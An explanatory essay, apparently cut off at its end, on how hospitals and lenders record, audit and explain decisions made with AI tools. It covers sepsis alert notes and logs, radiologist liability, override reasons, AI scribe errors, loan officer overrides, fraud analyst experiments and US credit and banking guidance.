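Mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality when the AI had found it than when the AI had missed it too. AZmed, which sells such software, reports in its post *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9% judged against the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality. According to Brown University, an AI that catches what a radiologist misses could leave him worse off in court than if he had worked without one.

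AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants who learned the AI's error rates placed less blame on a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Cheng and Shroff (2025) summarise the result the same way in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

The Michigan sepsis figures show why this information is relevant. Of every 100 patients who reached the alert threshold, 87 did not develop sepsis, so disagreeing with the alert was usually correct. A juror who doesn't know this may think a doctor was careless to dismiss an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis. The figures are a good defence for a doctor who examined the patient and decided against antibiotics, but a poor one for a doctor who never went to look, because a 13% risk of sepsis easily justifies a visit to the bedside.

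To use this defence, a hospital needs error rates for its own patients and threshold. The share of correct alerts varies between health systems, so the vendor's average could lead a jury to overestimate or underestimate the tool's accuracy at that hospital.

In a second experiment, published in 2026, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the order of work affects blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. In one group's version, the radiologist looked at the scan after the AI had flagged it, and he called it normal. In the other's, he read the scan on his own first and then again with the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less inclined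 to blame the radiologist who had read the scan twice.

Both experiments used short invented cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and must reach a verdict together, which could strengthen or weaken these effects. AJMC (2026) notes that the second study can't be used to predict the results of real trials, and that nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

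The second result could also lead hospitals to adopt double reading to protect themselves in court rather than to improve care. The radiologist who read the scan twice made the same mistake as the other one and did the patient the same harm. In trials so far, deciding before seeing the AI's output has not clearly improved accuracy, and it may make radiologists slow to accept correct advice. A hospital that adopts double reading should therefore check how often its radiologists change their minds when the AI is right.

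## What should the record of an AI-assisted decision contain?

Investigating a single patient's death requires much the same facts as checking how often a hospital's radiologists change their minds when the AI is right. Those facts belong in three separate records. The *clinical note* explains the patient's care to the next clinician. The *audit log* automatically records what the system showed, to whom and when, and what the clinician did next. The *tool file* contains the hospital's information on the product itself, including its test results, its alert threshold and the problems staff have reported.

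Hospitals accumulate these records even when they don't plan them. According to Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026), a single AI transcription workflow can produce audio, transcripts, summaries, draft notes and system logs, each with its own privacy, retention and disclosure risks.

### The note: a sepsis alert after a seizure

Suppose a 34-year-old man with epilepsy has a tonic-clonic seizure on a hospital ward at 14:05. A nurse takes blood 15 minutes later, and at 14:35 a sepsis alert appears with a score of 41, above the hospital's threshold of 30. His heart rate is 124, and his lactate is 8.1 mmol/L, about four times the upper limit of normal. Lactate rises in severe sepsis, but muscles also release it when they work hard, as they do in a seizure. Nass, Zur and colleagues (2019, *Acute metabolic effects of tonic‐clonic seizures*) measured lactate after 39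 seizures. On average it rose to 8.7 times its earlier level, and it returned to that level within two hours.

The doctor examines the man, finds no sign of infection and decides against antibiotics. A poor note of her decision would be:

> AI reviewed, disagree.

The doctor on the night shift can't tell from this which advice she disagreed with, whether she examined the patient or what would change her mind. A good note needs only four sentences:

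> A sepsis alert fired at 14:35 (score 41), and I examined him at 14:45. His heart rate is 124 and his lactate is 8.1 after a witnessed seizure at 14:05. He has no fever, low blood pressure or sign of infection. I think the seizure explains both results, so I am not starting antibiotics. Repeat lactate and observations at 16:15, and call me to reassess for sepsis if lactate is still raised or he develops a fever.

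| Content of the note | Question it helps a reader answer later |
|---|---|
| The alert and the time of the examination | Did she know about the warning, and did she go to see him? |
| Her own assessment and the findings behind it | Was her explanation reasonable on the facts she had? |
| The action, including treatment she withheld | What did she decide? |
| The next check and what would change the plan | What should colleagues do if she is wrong? |

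The last sentence matters most for the patient's safety. An infection can trigger a seizure in someone with epilepsy, so her explanation could be correct but incomplete. If the seizure alone raised his lactate, the second result should be close to normal, so a colleague who sees that it is still high will know to look for another cause.

### The log entry for the same decision

The software version and most of the inputs belong in the log rather than the note because they would not help anyone treat the patient.

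| Field | Entry for this patient | Question it helps a reviewer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Sepsis model 2.4, threshold 30 | Which test results apply to this score? |
| Inputs and their times | Heart rate 124 (14:30), lactate 8.1 (14:20), temperature 36.8°C (14:30), white cell count missing | Were the data correct, and what did the model lack? |
| Output and confidence as displayed | Score 41 in a red banner, no confidence figure | What could the doctor see? |
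| Time shown and opened | Shown 14:35, opened by the ward doctor 14:41 | Did the warning reach her in time? |
| Her assessment before the alert | None recorded; no cultures or antibiotics ordered | Could the alert have changed her mind? |
| Action | Examined patient, withheld antibiotics, ordered repeat lactate | What did she do next? |
| Reason | Another cause explains the findings: seizure (link to note) | Why did she depart from the advice? |
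| Outcome | Lactate 1.7 and heart rate 88 at 16:15; no infection found by discharge | Was she right? |

A reviewer who compares the two records can see that the doctor knew about the seizure and that the model's input did not include it. That justifies an override much better than general distrust of AI does. The software can fill in the later laboratory results automatically, but a person has to judge whether the patient had sepsis.

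The action field needs more than "accepted" or "overridden". This doctor went to the bedside because of the alert but withheld the treatment it was meant to prompt, so either word would mislead. Decisions like hers are common. In *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen*, clinicians stepped up antibiotics after only 22.7% of positive screens and found a new infection in 13.2%.

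### When the doctor accepts the advice

Notes seldom mention advice that the clinician followed. Suppose the same tool flags a 71-year-old woman, and the doctor writes "Urinary sepsis, antibiotics started." A reader would assume that the doctor had suspected sepsis without help. A fuller note might be:

> Sepsis alert at 09:10 (score 44). I had put her confusion down to a new sleeping tablet, but she also has a temperature of 38.6 and cloudy urine. Probable urinary sepsis; cultures taken, antibiotics started at 09:35.

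The second sentence records the doctor's first judgement, which the log could not capture. It also gives the hospital evidence that the alert changed a patient's treatment. If doctors mention the tool only when they reject it, anyone reading the notes will find its false alarms but few of its successes.

In *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), health lawyer Dan Silverboard advises physicians to document whether they used AI, whether they followed it and why. Under American Medical Association (AMA) policy, the medical record should document any AI use that directly affects a patient's care, but documentation should not add to the administrative burden. Both aims are achievable if a log records every use automatically and the doctor writes a sentence only when the AI's advice changed her plan or the decision has serious consequences.

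### The file on the tool

The tool file saves staff from repeating the same information for every patient. It should keep old versions, because an investigator may ask about a score from three years ago.

| Contents of the file | Question it helps a reviewer answer |
|---|---|
| Version, dates in use and regulatory status | Which product produced this output? |
| Intended patients, setting and known limitations | Was the tool suitable for this patient? |
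| Test results from the vendor and from the hospital | How often was an alert like this correct here? |
| Alert threshold, and who chose it and why | Did the hospital accept this rate of missed cases and false alarms? |
| Pictures of each version of the screen | How prominent was the warning? |
| For an LLM, the standing instructions and the documents it searches | Why might it have answered this way? |
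| Updates, complaints and monitoring results | Had anyone noticed the problem before? |

Much of the information in the record has to come from the vendor. *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026) reproduces an AMA policy under which developers should disclose a tool's intended population, limitations, training data, validation and maintenance, and buyers should think carefully before using a product without that information. A hospital could use the list as a template for its contracts.

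Gold proposed to the AMA in April 2026 that physicians meet weekly, fortnightly or monthly to review every patient whose care involved an AI recommendation. A hospital with a sepsis alert that fires often could not review every patient, but it could review a random sample and every case of serious harm. If several doctors had overridden alerts for patients who had recently had seizures, the group could ask the vendor to add recent seizures to the model's inputs, or could put a reminder on the screen.

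### Prompts, outputs and exposure in litigation

People who advise hospitals disagree about how much of this material to keep. Some want prompts and outputs preserved because nobody can reliably reproduce an LLM's answer later. The American Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* warned in 2024 that LLMs constantly evolve and might respond differently to the same facts from one day or month to the next. Idem Labs, which reconstructs the AI's part in medical records for lawyers, claims that most American hospitals can't tell which model wrote which sentence of a signed note. Glacis' *When AI hallucinations become malpractice risk* urges buyers to ask vendors exactly what they log for each answer. Both companies have a commercial interest in fuller records, so Idem Labs' claim about most hospitals needs independent support.

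Some lawyers, by contrast, want the note kept short, including James Flynn and Alaap Shah of Epstein Becker Green, who spoke to Healthcare IT News in 2026. Flynn asks whether an output materially informed or documented the clinical decision. He accepts that prompts and confidence scores may be useful for audit, but says that in the note "excess AI artifacts muddy that narrative", and that keeping too much creates legal risk in litigation. Shah would put content the clinician has reviewed in the medical record, handle drafts and advice under a retention policy, and store logs and confidence figures in separate technical files.

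Shah also wants a record of how the hospital managed the risk, so the two positions are closer than they appear. But he doesn't want it stored in the note, where a doctor looking for an allergy would have to scroll past dozens of sepsis scores.

Deciding what to delete is harder, and depends on what an investigator would need. For the man with the seizure, she needs the inputs, the model version and the score shown on the screen. A conventional risk model has no prompt to preserve, and it normally gives the same score for the same inputs, so she can rerun it if the hospital has kept the old version.

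When a doctor consults an LLM, the record should also include the prompt and the LLM's exact answer. In the case of the pregnant woman with rosacea for whom an LLM recommended doxycycline, an investigator would need the prompt to tell whether the doctor left out the pregnancy or the LLM failed to account for it. The investigator would need the exact answer to tell whether the doctor overlooked a warning.

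The hospital should keep a log of what the clinician entered and saw for as long as it keeps the note. The log should include any confidence figure on the screen, because it may have influenced her. The figure belongs in the note only if it explains what she did, for example "the tool marked this answer as uncertain, so I called the consultant". Shah's rule would keep even this out of the note, which seems too strict. Confidence figures and alternative answers that no clinician saw are useful for testing the tool but are little help in judging the clinician's conduct, so the hospital can delete them sooner.

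The risk of a lawsuit is a weak reason to delete what the clinician saw. A log can show that a doctor ignored a clear warning, but it can also show that the warning never reached her. A court can also still obtain material that has been moved out of the note. Privacy is a better reason to limit what is kept, since prompts and audio can contain details that the patient's care never required. *Always On*, from the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, recommends written policies for keeping and destroying audio, and legal advice on disclosure rules in lawsuits. A hospital that deletes recordings on a schedule set in advance can explain a missing one much more easily than a hospital that deleted it after a complaint.

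### Do required reasons tell reviewers anything?

Studies of medication alerts suggest that requiring physicians to give a reason for an override often produces no useful information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh. The software required physicians to choose a reason from a menu, but they chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert, for another 43.4%. These two choices made up 81% of all overrides. Physicians typed a reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

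A decision can be sound even when the reason recorded for it is empty. Pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides against the patients' records and considered 79% appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined overrides of drug interaction alerts in American primary care. For 80 of them, the clinician had chosen "other" without explaining, and reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70. The explanation was therefore often in the notes already, where it was more useful to colleagues.

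A specific reason can also be misleading. In the same study, clinicians promised to "monitor as recommended" in 121 of the overrides that reviewers considered appropriate, but did so in only 43. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so others may do better. The promise to repeat the lactate does little for the man with the seizure unless someone repeats it. The software could offer to order the test when the doctor selects that reason, and the log could then show whether it was done.

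The menu of override reasons is often part of the problem. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found 177 different reasons in use at ten American sites. Some of these reasons deferred the decision to another clinician, who often couldn't see the reason entered. A sepsis alert may need only a few choices, such as "another cause explains the findings", "already treating" and "data are wrong", plus an optional line of text.

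That optional line can be useful if someone reads it. A student reviewing overrides at Partners HealthCare in Boston happened to notice that some comments pointed to faulty alerts, which led to the discovery of five malfunctions (Healthcare IT News, *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*). Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then studied the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments, and judged 62 broken and another 13 in need of improvement (*Cranky comments*, 2018). Comments on a kidney disease alert also included useful complaints, such as that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug (*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*).

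Free text therefore seems more useful for finding faults in the tool than for judging individual clinicians. The few clinicians who write comments are probably the most annoyed, so they help identify what is broken, but their comments are not a representative sample of decisions.

### Does having to justify a decision change it?

A hospital might require clinicians to record their reasons in the hope that they would think harder, even if nobody learned much from what they wrote. The main experiments on this idea come from aviation. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes one that measured how much people over-rely on an automated aid. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Those with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. On six occasions the aid recommended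 something that the instruments contradicted, and these students followed it 3.92 times on average. They also missed an average of 2.44 of six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 among students without the aid.

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that people who felt accountable for their accuracy showed less automation bias. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), participants also made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

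In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful in general. Pilots already answer for their mistakes at work, so being told they were accountable in the experiment may have added little. The same could be true of doctors, who can lose their licence.

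More recent work doesn't settle the matter. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy shared more. But sharing resources is a different skill from noticing bad advice. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins considers it unclear whether the older findings apply to people working with today's systems.

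A compulsory reason box does little to hold clinicians accountable, because they soon learn whether anyone reads it. The Riyadh physicians who typed "CCCC" evidently did not expect anyone to ask about it. The same effort would be more useful if a colleague discussed a small random sample of each clinician's decisions with them, including decisions to accept the tool's advice, and asked whether they made sense given the information available. The experiments with students make this plausible, but none of them tested it in a hospital.

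### Signing for a review that did not happen

A clinician's signature on a note normally means that they have checked it. AI makes it easier to sign without checking, especially when an LLM has drafted the note from a recorded conversation. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *Charting with AI* warns that such drafts may include findings that nobody observed. Errors may be common. Idem Labs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026) reports that Ontario's Auditor General found inaccuracies in all 20 of the approved AI scribes it examined, and that 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.

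Midwest Medical Edition's *Virtual Scribing* says that clinicians who sign a document are responsible for its content, however it was produced. It also says that a general disclaimer about possible errors offers them no real protection and may increase their liability.

Drafting tools also make the good note weaker evidence. The four sentences about the seizure are convincing because a doctor who had not examined the patient would find them hard to write. An LLM with access to the chart could produce them in seconds, including the claim that the doctor found no sign of infection. The log should show which text the software drafted and what the clinician changed. A tool should not draft a statement that the clinician examined the patient or considered the advice until she has entered that fact herself.

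The log can also show how long a clinician had a document open. The AMA's 2024 report cites an extreme example of short review times from insurance. According to a ProPublica investigation, Cigna's tools denied 300,000 claims in two months, with an average review of 1.2 seconds per claim.

Viewing time is weak evidence of how carefully a doctor reviewed a single decision. She may think for ten minutes at the bedside and sign in five seconds, or leave a screen open while she answers the phone. A pattern of two-second reviews is more informative, though it may reflect staffing more than the people who signed. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. A hospital that gives its staff no time to check drafts shouldn't treat their signatures as proof that they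 checked them.

### Measuring reliance from the log

If the log includes the clinician's answer from before they saw the AI's, a hospital can calculate the two reliance rates from its own patients. Suppose its radiologists check 2,000 scans for a suspected fracture and record an answer before and after seeing the AI's. On 200 scans, the radiologist's first answer differs from the AI's. Exactly one of them is right each time, because the only possible answers are "fracture" and "no fracture". Reviewers who don't know which answer came from the AI then determine which was right for each of those 200 scans.

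| | AI right, radiologist first wrong | AI wrong, radiologist first right |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist switched to the AI's answer | 78 | 12 |
| Radiologist kept her own answer | 42 | 68 |
| Total | 120 | 80 |

Relative AI reliance is 78/120, or 65%, and relative self-reliance is 68/80, or 85%. The radiologists rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, so a campaign against automation bias would address the smaller problem. The hospital can calculate both rates by reviewing only these 200 scans, though it would still need to sample the other 1,800 to find errors that the radiologist and the AI both made. Figures for one radiologist would be much less precise, since the 85% for the whole department already has a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 91%.

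If the log holds only the AI's answer and the final one, the 90 scans on which the radiologist switched to the AI's answer look the same as the 1,800 on which the two agreed from the start. All 12 cases of over-reliance are among those 90. The log still shows the 110 scans on which she kept her own answer, and a review would find that she was right about 68 of them. An audit of overrides alone can therefore find under-reliance, but not cases in which a radiologist gave up a right answer.

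A hospital that can't ask radiologists for a first answer on every scan could ask on a random one in ten. Radiologists might take more care on those scans, and some would enter a token answer, but the sample would be better than no first answers. Sepsis alerts have to appear before the clinician's judgement, but the log can still record whether anyone had already ordered cultures or antibiotics. An order suggests that someone suspected infection, but the lack of one is harder to interpret, because the doctor may have considered sepsis and rejected it, or may not yet have thought about the patient.

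## How do lenders and fraud analysts handle the same problems?

Lenders and fraud analysts use scores much as clinicians do, and make similar mistakes with them. But unlike a hospital, which can go back to a disputed scan and find out who was right, a lender often can't check its decision to refuse an applicant, because it never learns whether she would have repaid.

### A loan officer and an alert queue

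Suppose a small firm applies for a loan and a model estimates its probability of default at 12%. The bank normally refuses anything above 10%, but the loan officer wants to override the refusal because she knows the firm has just won a large contract, which isn't in the model's data. Lenders differ in whether they allow this. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, describe some lenders that had to follow a model's recommendation strictly, others that could depart from it within limits, and others that needed a senior manager's approval.

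A fraud analyst works through a queue that a model has already sorted. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the queue at a large online retailer, where a model scores every purchase from 0 to 1,000. The software approves purchases that score below 500 (82% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3%). Analysts review most of the rest. They see the addresses, items, device and card history, and they approve the purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

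Anti-money-laundering teams at banks also work through alerts. An analyst either closes each alert or investigates further, and the investigation may end in a report to the government.

| | Sepsis alert | Business loan | Card fraud | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the warning is right | 13% to 26% of alerts | Depends on the bank's cut-off | 15% of reviewed purchases are fraudulent | 18% of alerts in one test of simple rules |
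| Time per case | Minutes, often urgent | Often hours or days | About a minute | Minutes to hours |
| When the outcome becomes known | Within days | After months or years, for approved loans only | When the cardholder disputes the charge | Often never |
| Who pays for a missed case | The patient | The lender | The merchant | Victims of the crime, and sometimes the bank |
| Who pays for a false alarm | The patient | The applicant, and the lender in lost profit | The customer, and the merchant in lost sales | The customer, and the bank in staff time |

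The 18% comes from *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), where simple rules caught 78% of the truly suspicious alerts but most of their warnings were false. An analyst working with those rules has much the same problem as a nurse who receives sepsis alerts at Michigan. The last two rows differ more. A clinician's missed cases and false alarms both mostly harm the patient, whereas a lender or merchant loses money itself on missed cases, and its false alarms harm both it and its customers. If it counts only its own losses, it will turn away too many people.

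### The outcomes that lenders never see

Suppose a loan officer reviews 200 applications close to the bank's cut-off, approves 100 and refuses 100. A repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $6,000. Ten of the approved borrowers default. The table shows two possibilities for the people she refused.

| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | Effect on the bank of refusing all 100 |
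|---|---|
| 10 | Lost $30,000 in profit |
| 40 | Saved $180,000 |

Her judgement was worthless in the first case, since the people she refused were as reliable as those she approved, but very valuable in the second. The bank's records are identical in both cases. Costello and colleagues note that this is why most research on lending can study bad loans that a lender made but not good loans that it refused.

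The gap also affects the next version of the model. If the bank trains it only on people who got loans, it learns little about the kinds of applicant the bank refuses, and old mistakes about them can persist.

A bank can find out by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it lent to 20 of the 100, it would expect two defaults in the first case and eight in the second. The experiment would cost about $36,000 in the second case, which is cheap for a bank that makes thousands of similar decisions.

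Hospitals have the opposite problem, because they can't tell whether a patient who recovered on antibiotics would have recovered without them. But hospitals can usually see what happens to patients they don't treat, so they can count the sepsis cases that an alert missed.

### Lenders who could adjust the model

Costello and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 428 lenders, all of them suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers used a service called Credit2B, whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. From the end of November 2018, about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, could move a slider to raise or lower that limit if they knew something the model didn't. The others saw the recommendation as before. (Costello was on Credit2B's advisory board.)

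Suppliers already departed from the recommendations by 62% on average, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The slider increased these departures by 18% compared with the other group. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider, so on average their adjustments contained useful information.

The gain came from customers that were private firms without social media accounts, about which little was public. The slider made no detectable difference to late payment among public companies or private firms on social media, and it increased late payment among customers with many competing suppliers. Orders rose by 68% more in the slider group, so suppliers may have accepted the risk to win sales, but the researchers couldn't link the orders to particular customers.

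Radiologists in the X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues also gained from new information (the patient's history) but not from the AI's reading of an image they could already see. The subgroup results in the slider experiment need some caution, because the researchers had not registered a plan for them in advance, and two months is a short time in lending. Credit2B also did not save the slider's positions, so the researchers had to infer each override from the amount lent. A bank reviewing the decisions would have had the same difficulty.

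People can also do worse than a model. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, loans that an algorithm underwrote earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans that people underwrote. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. They also fell further behind around thresholds where their own interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that loan officers at a lender to small businesses added more to profits when they used "soft" information, and less when their incentives interfered.

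Explanations may help lenders choose which recommendations to override. Wang, Zhang and Lu's *The Power of Disagreement* (2025) reports a field experiment in which only some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu described the results in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree, especially when the factors seemed to contradict each other. Evaluators working with the algorithm refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones, but disagreeing too often made their decisions worse.

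Lu gave no figures in the interview, so the gain could be small. The result is still more favourable than most of those for clinicians, perhaps because an evaluator can check a contradiction. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, an earlier field experiment at an Asian microloan company, found that evaluators made better decisions when they had explanations together with a large amount of information about the applicant. The information would have given them more to check the explanations against.

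### Fraud analysts with scores and explanations

Two experiments with the same three professional analysts reached different conclusions about whether a fraud score helps. Both used purchases from 2019 and a random forest, an older type of model that averages many decision trees. The analysts first saw only the purchase data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with the six factors that had most affected the score. Three common methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter) identified the factors.

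In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave the analysts samples in which half the purchases were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate of 15% and a larger sample, with 500 purchases for each display.

| Shown to analysts | Accuracy, 50% fraud | Seconds per case | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Seconds per case | Frauds caught, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
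| Purchase data | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 49% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 49% |
| Data, score and explanation | 57% to 60% | 43 to 50 | 81% to 83% | 58 to 67 | 38% to 41% |

In the first experiment, the score seemed to make analysts less accurate. In the second, it made them more accurate and about 28 seconds faster, and they passed 2.2% of cases to a senior analyst instead of 5.9%. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate distorted the first result, because analysts used to seeing mostly honest customers had to judge a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent.

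Accuracy is misleading in the second experiment too. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were with any display. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured how much revenue the errors cost:

revenue lost = (0.8 × value of honest purchases declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all honest purchases)

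Approving a $100 fraud costs the merchant $300, because it loses the goods, pays fees and attracts more fraud. Declining an honest $100 purchase costs $80, because the customer may not pay another way and may not come back. By the same reasoning as for medical treatment, declining is worthwhile when the probability of fraud exceeds 80/(80 + 300), or 21%.

By this measure, analysts lost 9.5% of possible revenue with the data alone and 8.9% with the score, a difference that could be due to chance. Approving everything would have lost about 13% if frauds were worth as much as other purchases on average. The score mainly kept analysts from declining honest customers, an error that costs the merchant less than approving a fraud. A declined customer's inconvenience counts in this formula only if she takes her business elsewhere.

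With the explanations, analysts made no better decisions than with the score alone, and they took longer. They still felt more certain, and said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with an explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone. Explanations made of randomly chosen factors did not make analysts feel more certain, but analysts decided about as well with them as with the real ones.

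Both experiments had only three analysts, who always saw the displays in the same order, so some of the gain in speed could have come from practice. The experiments are still reasonable evidence against assuming that a list of factors helps an analyst who has a minute per case.

### Confidence figures and language models

The confidence an AI displays affects lending decisions as it does medical ones. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judging loan applications relied on an AI more, and found the task less demanding, when it showed high confidence. They had almost no lending experience, so the result may not apply to loan officers.

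Banks are also trying LLMs on their alert queues. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, an LLM used alone did worse than conventional machine learning. It caught 60% of suspicious alerts, and 31% of its escalations were correct. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a newer test on artificial data, found that LLMs reported laundering too often and concluded that the results do not support using an LLM on its own.

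A more promising use of LLMs is to explain another model's alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. One model finds suspicious accounts, and an LLM briefly explains why each one looks risky. Monthly alerts rose from 211 under the old rules to 302, and the share that were useful rose from 61% to more than 89%. Useful alerts therefore rose from about 129 to 269 a month, while false ones fell from about 82 to 33.

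Most of this improvement probably came from better detection. Analysts said the LLM's explanations made alerts easier to sort, but there was no comparison group without explanations. If analysts' verdicts decide which alerts count as useful, persuasive explanations could also raise the figure even if no more money mules were caught. A trial could test this by giving half the analysts alerts without explanations and having investigators who hadn't read the explanations check the verdicts.

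Two registered trials may provide better evidence. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* plans to give randomly chosen loan officers an AI assistant trained on their bank's past loans. *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, due to run until the end of 2027, studies whether a trained colleague in the branch improves how loan officers use a bank's generative AI tool.

### Telling an applicant why she was refused

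Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant has to give her the specific, principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. "Your score was too low" is not enough. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 15%. Its model starts from a typical approved customer, whose risk is 4.7% (log-odds of −3.0), and adds an amount for each way the applicant differs.

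| Factor | Applicant | Typical approved customer | Added to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances as a share of limits | 92% | 30% | +0.9 |
| Payments over 30 days late in the past year | 2 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Age of oldest account | 14 months | 9 years | +0.3 |
| Income | $52,000 | $48,000 | −0.1 |

Her log-odds come to −1.2, a risk of 23%. With typical card balances, her risk would have been 11%, and with no late payments it would have been 13%, so either change would have got her the loan. A longer credit history would have reduced it only to 18%. The lender could therefore write:

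> We refused your application mainly because your card balances are high compared with your limits, and because you made two payments more than 30 days late in the past year.

The reasons a lender gives depend on which customers it compares the applicant with. If the lender compared her with customers who had only just qualified, and their balances averaged 80% of their limits, her own balances would add less than 0.2, and the late payments would become the main reason. With a more complicated model, the reasons also depend on the method used to explain the score. In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, SHAP and TreeInterpreter each listed six factors for the same model's scores, and only 53% of the factors matched. A lender should therefore choose its comparison group and method before it refuses anyone, and record both. If an officer refuses an applicant whom the model would have approved,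 the letter has to give the officer's reasons rather than factors from the model's score.

In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. In the first, the bureau said that a lender can't defend itself by claiming not to understand its own model, JD Supra reports. In the second, the bureau warned lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when none of the listed reasons is accurate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023). For example, a lender that refused an applicant because of frequent overdrafts should not tick "length of employment" just because the form has nothing closer.

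The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). This removed its published interpretation but did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons, and giving a false one carries the same legal risk as before.

### Checking models and overrides

SR 11-7, which became American bank regulators' main guidance on models in 2011, told banks to have models validated by people independent of the developers, and to track overrides and their results. It also told them to consider revising a model if overrides were frequent or kept improving on it.

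Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model scored as too risky, with an average predicted default risk of 20%. If only 24 of them (12%) default, the officers probably know something that the model should take into account. The bank can't do the same check on applicants whom officers refused despite acceptable scores, unless it lends to some of them.

The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they rescinded, including a 2021 statement on money-laundering models and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

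The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the central ideas. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it, compare its output with real outcomes, and apply the same principles to models they buy. The regulators still want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

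It is weaker in other respects. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It has no passage on tracking overrides, and it leaves out generative AI, so it does not cover an LLM that explains alerts to analysts. Banks are supposed to decide for themselves how to control such tools. Banks that already track overrides have good reason to continue, since the data are easy to keep and can reveal faults in the model.

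### Recording why a bank did or did not report a customer

An American bank that detects signs of a crime must file a suspicious-activity report, normally within 30 days, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and banking regulators issue new FAQs on suspicious activity reports*. The report includes a written account of what happened and why it looks suspicious. Unlike a refused borrower, the customer never sees the reasons, because the bank isn't allowed to tell her about the report.

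Banks don't have to explain a decision not to file. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) had encouraged them to do so, and banks complained that examiners expected more and more paperwork. In answers that the NCUA (2025), the regulator of credit unions, also published, the agencies confirmed that there was no such requirement. If a bank does keep a note, a short statement will usually be enough, for example:

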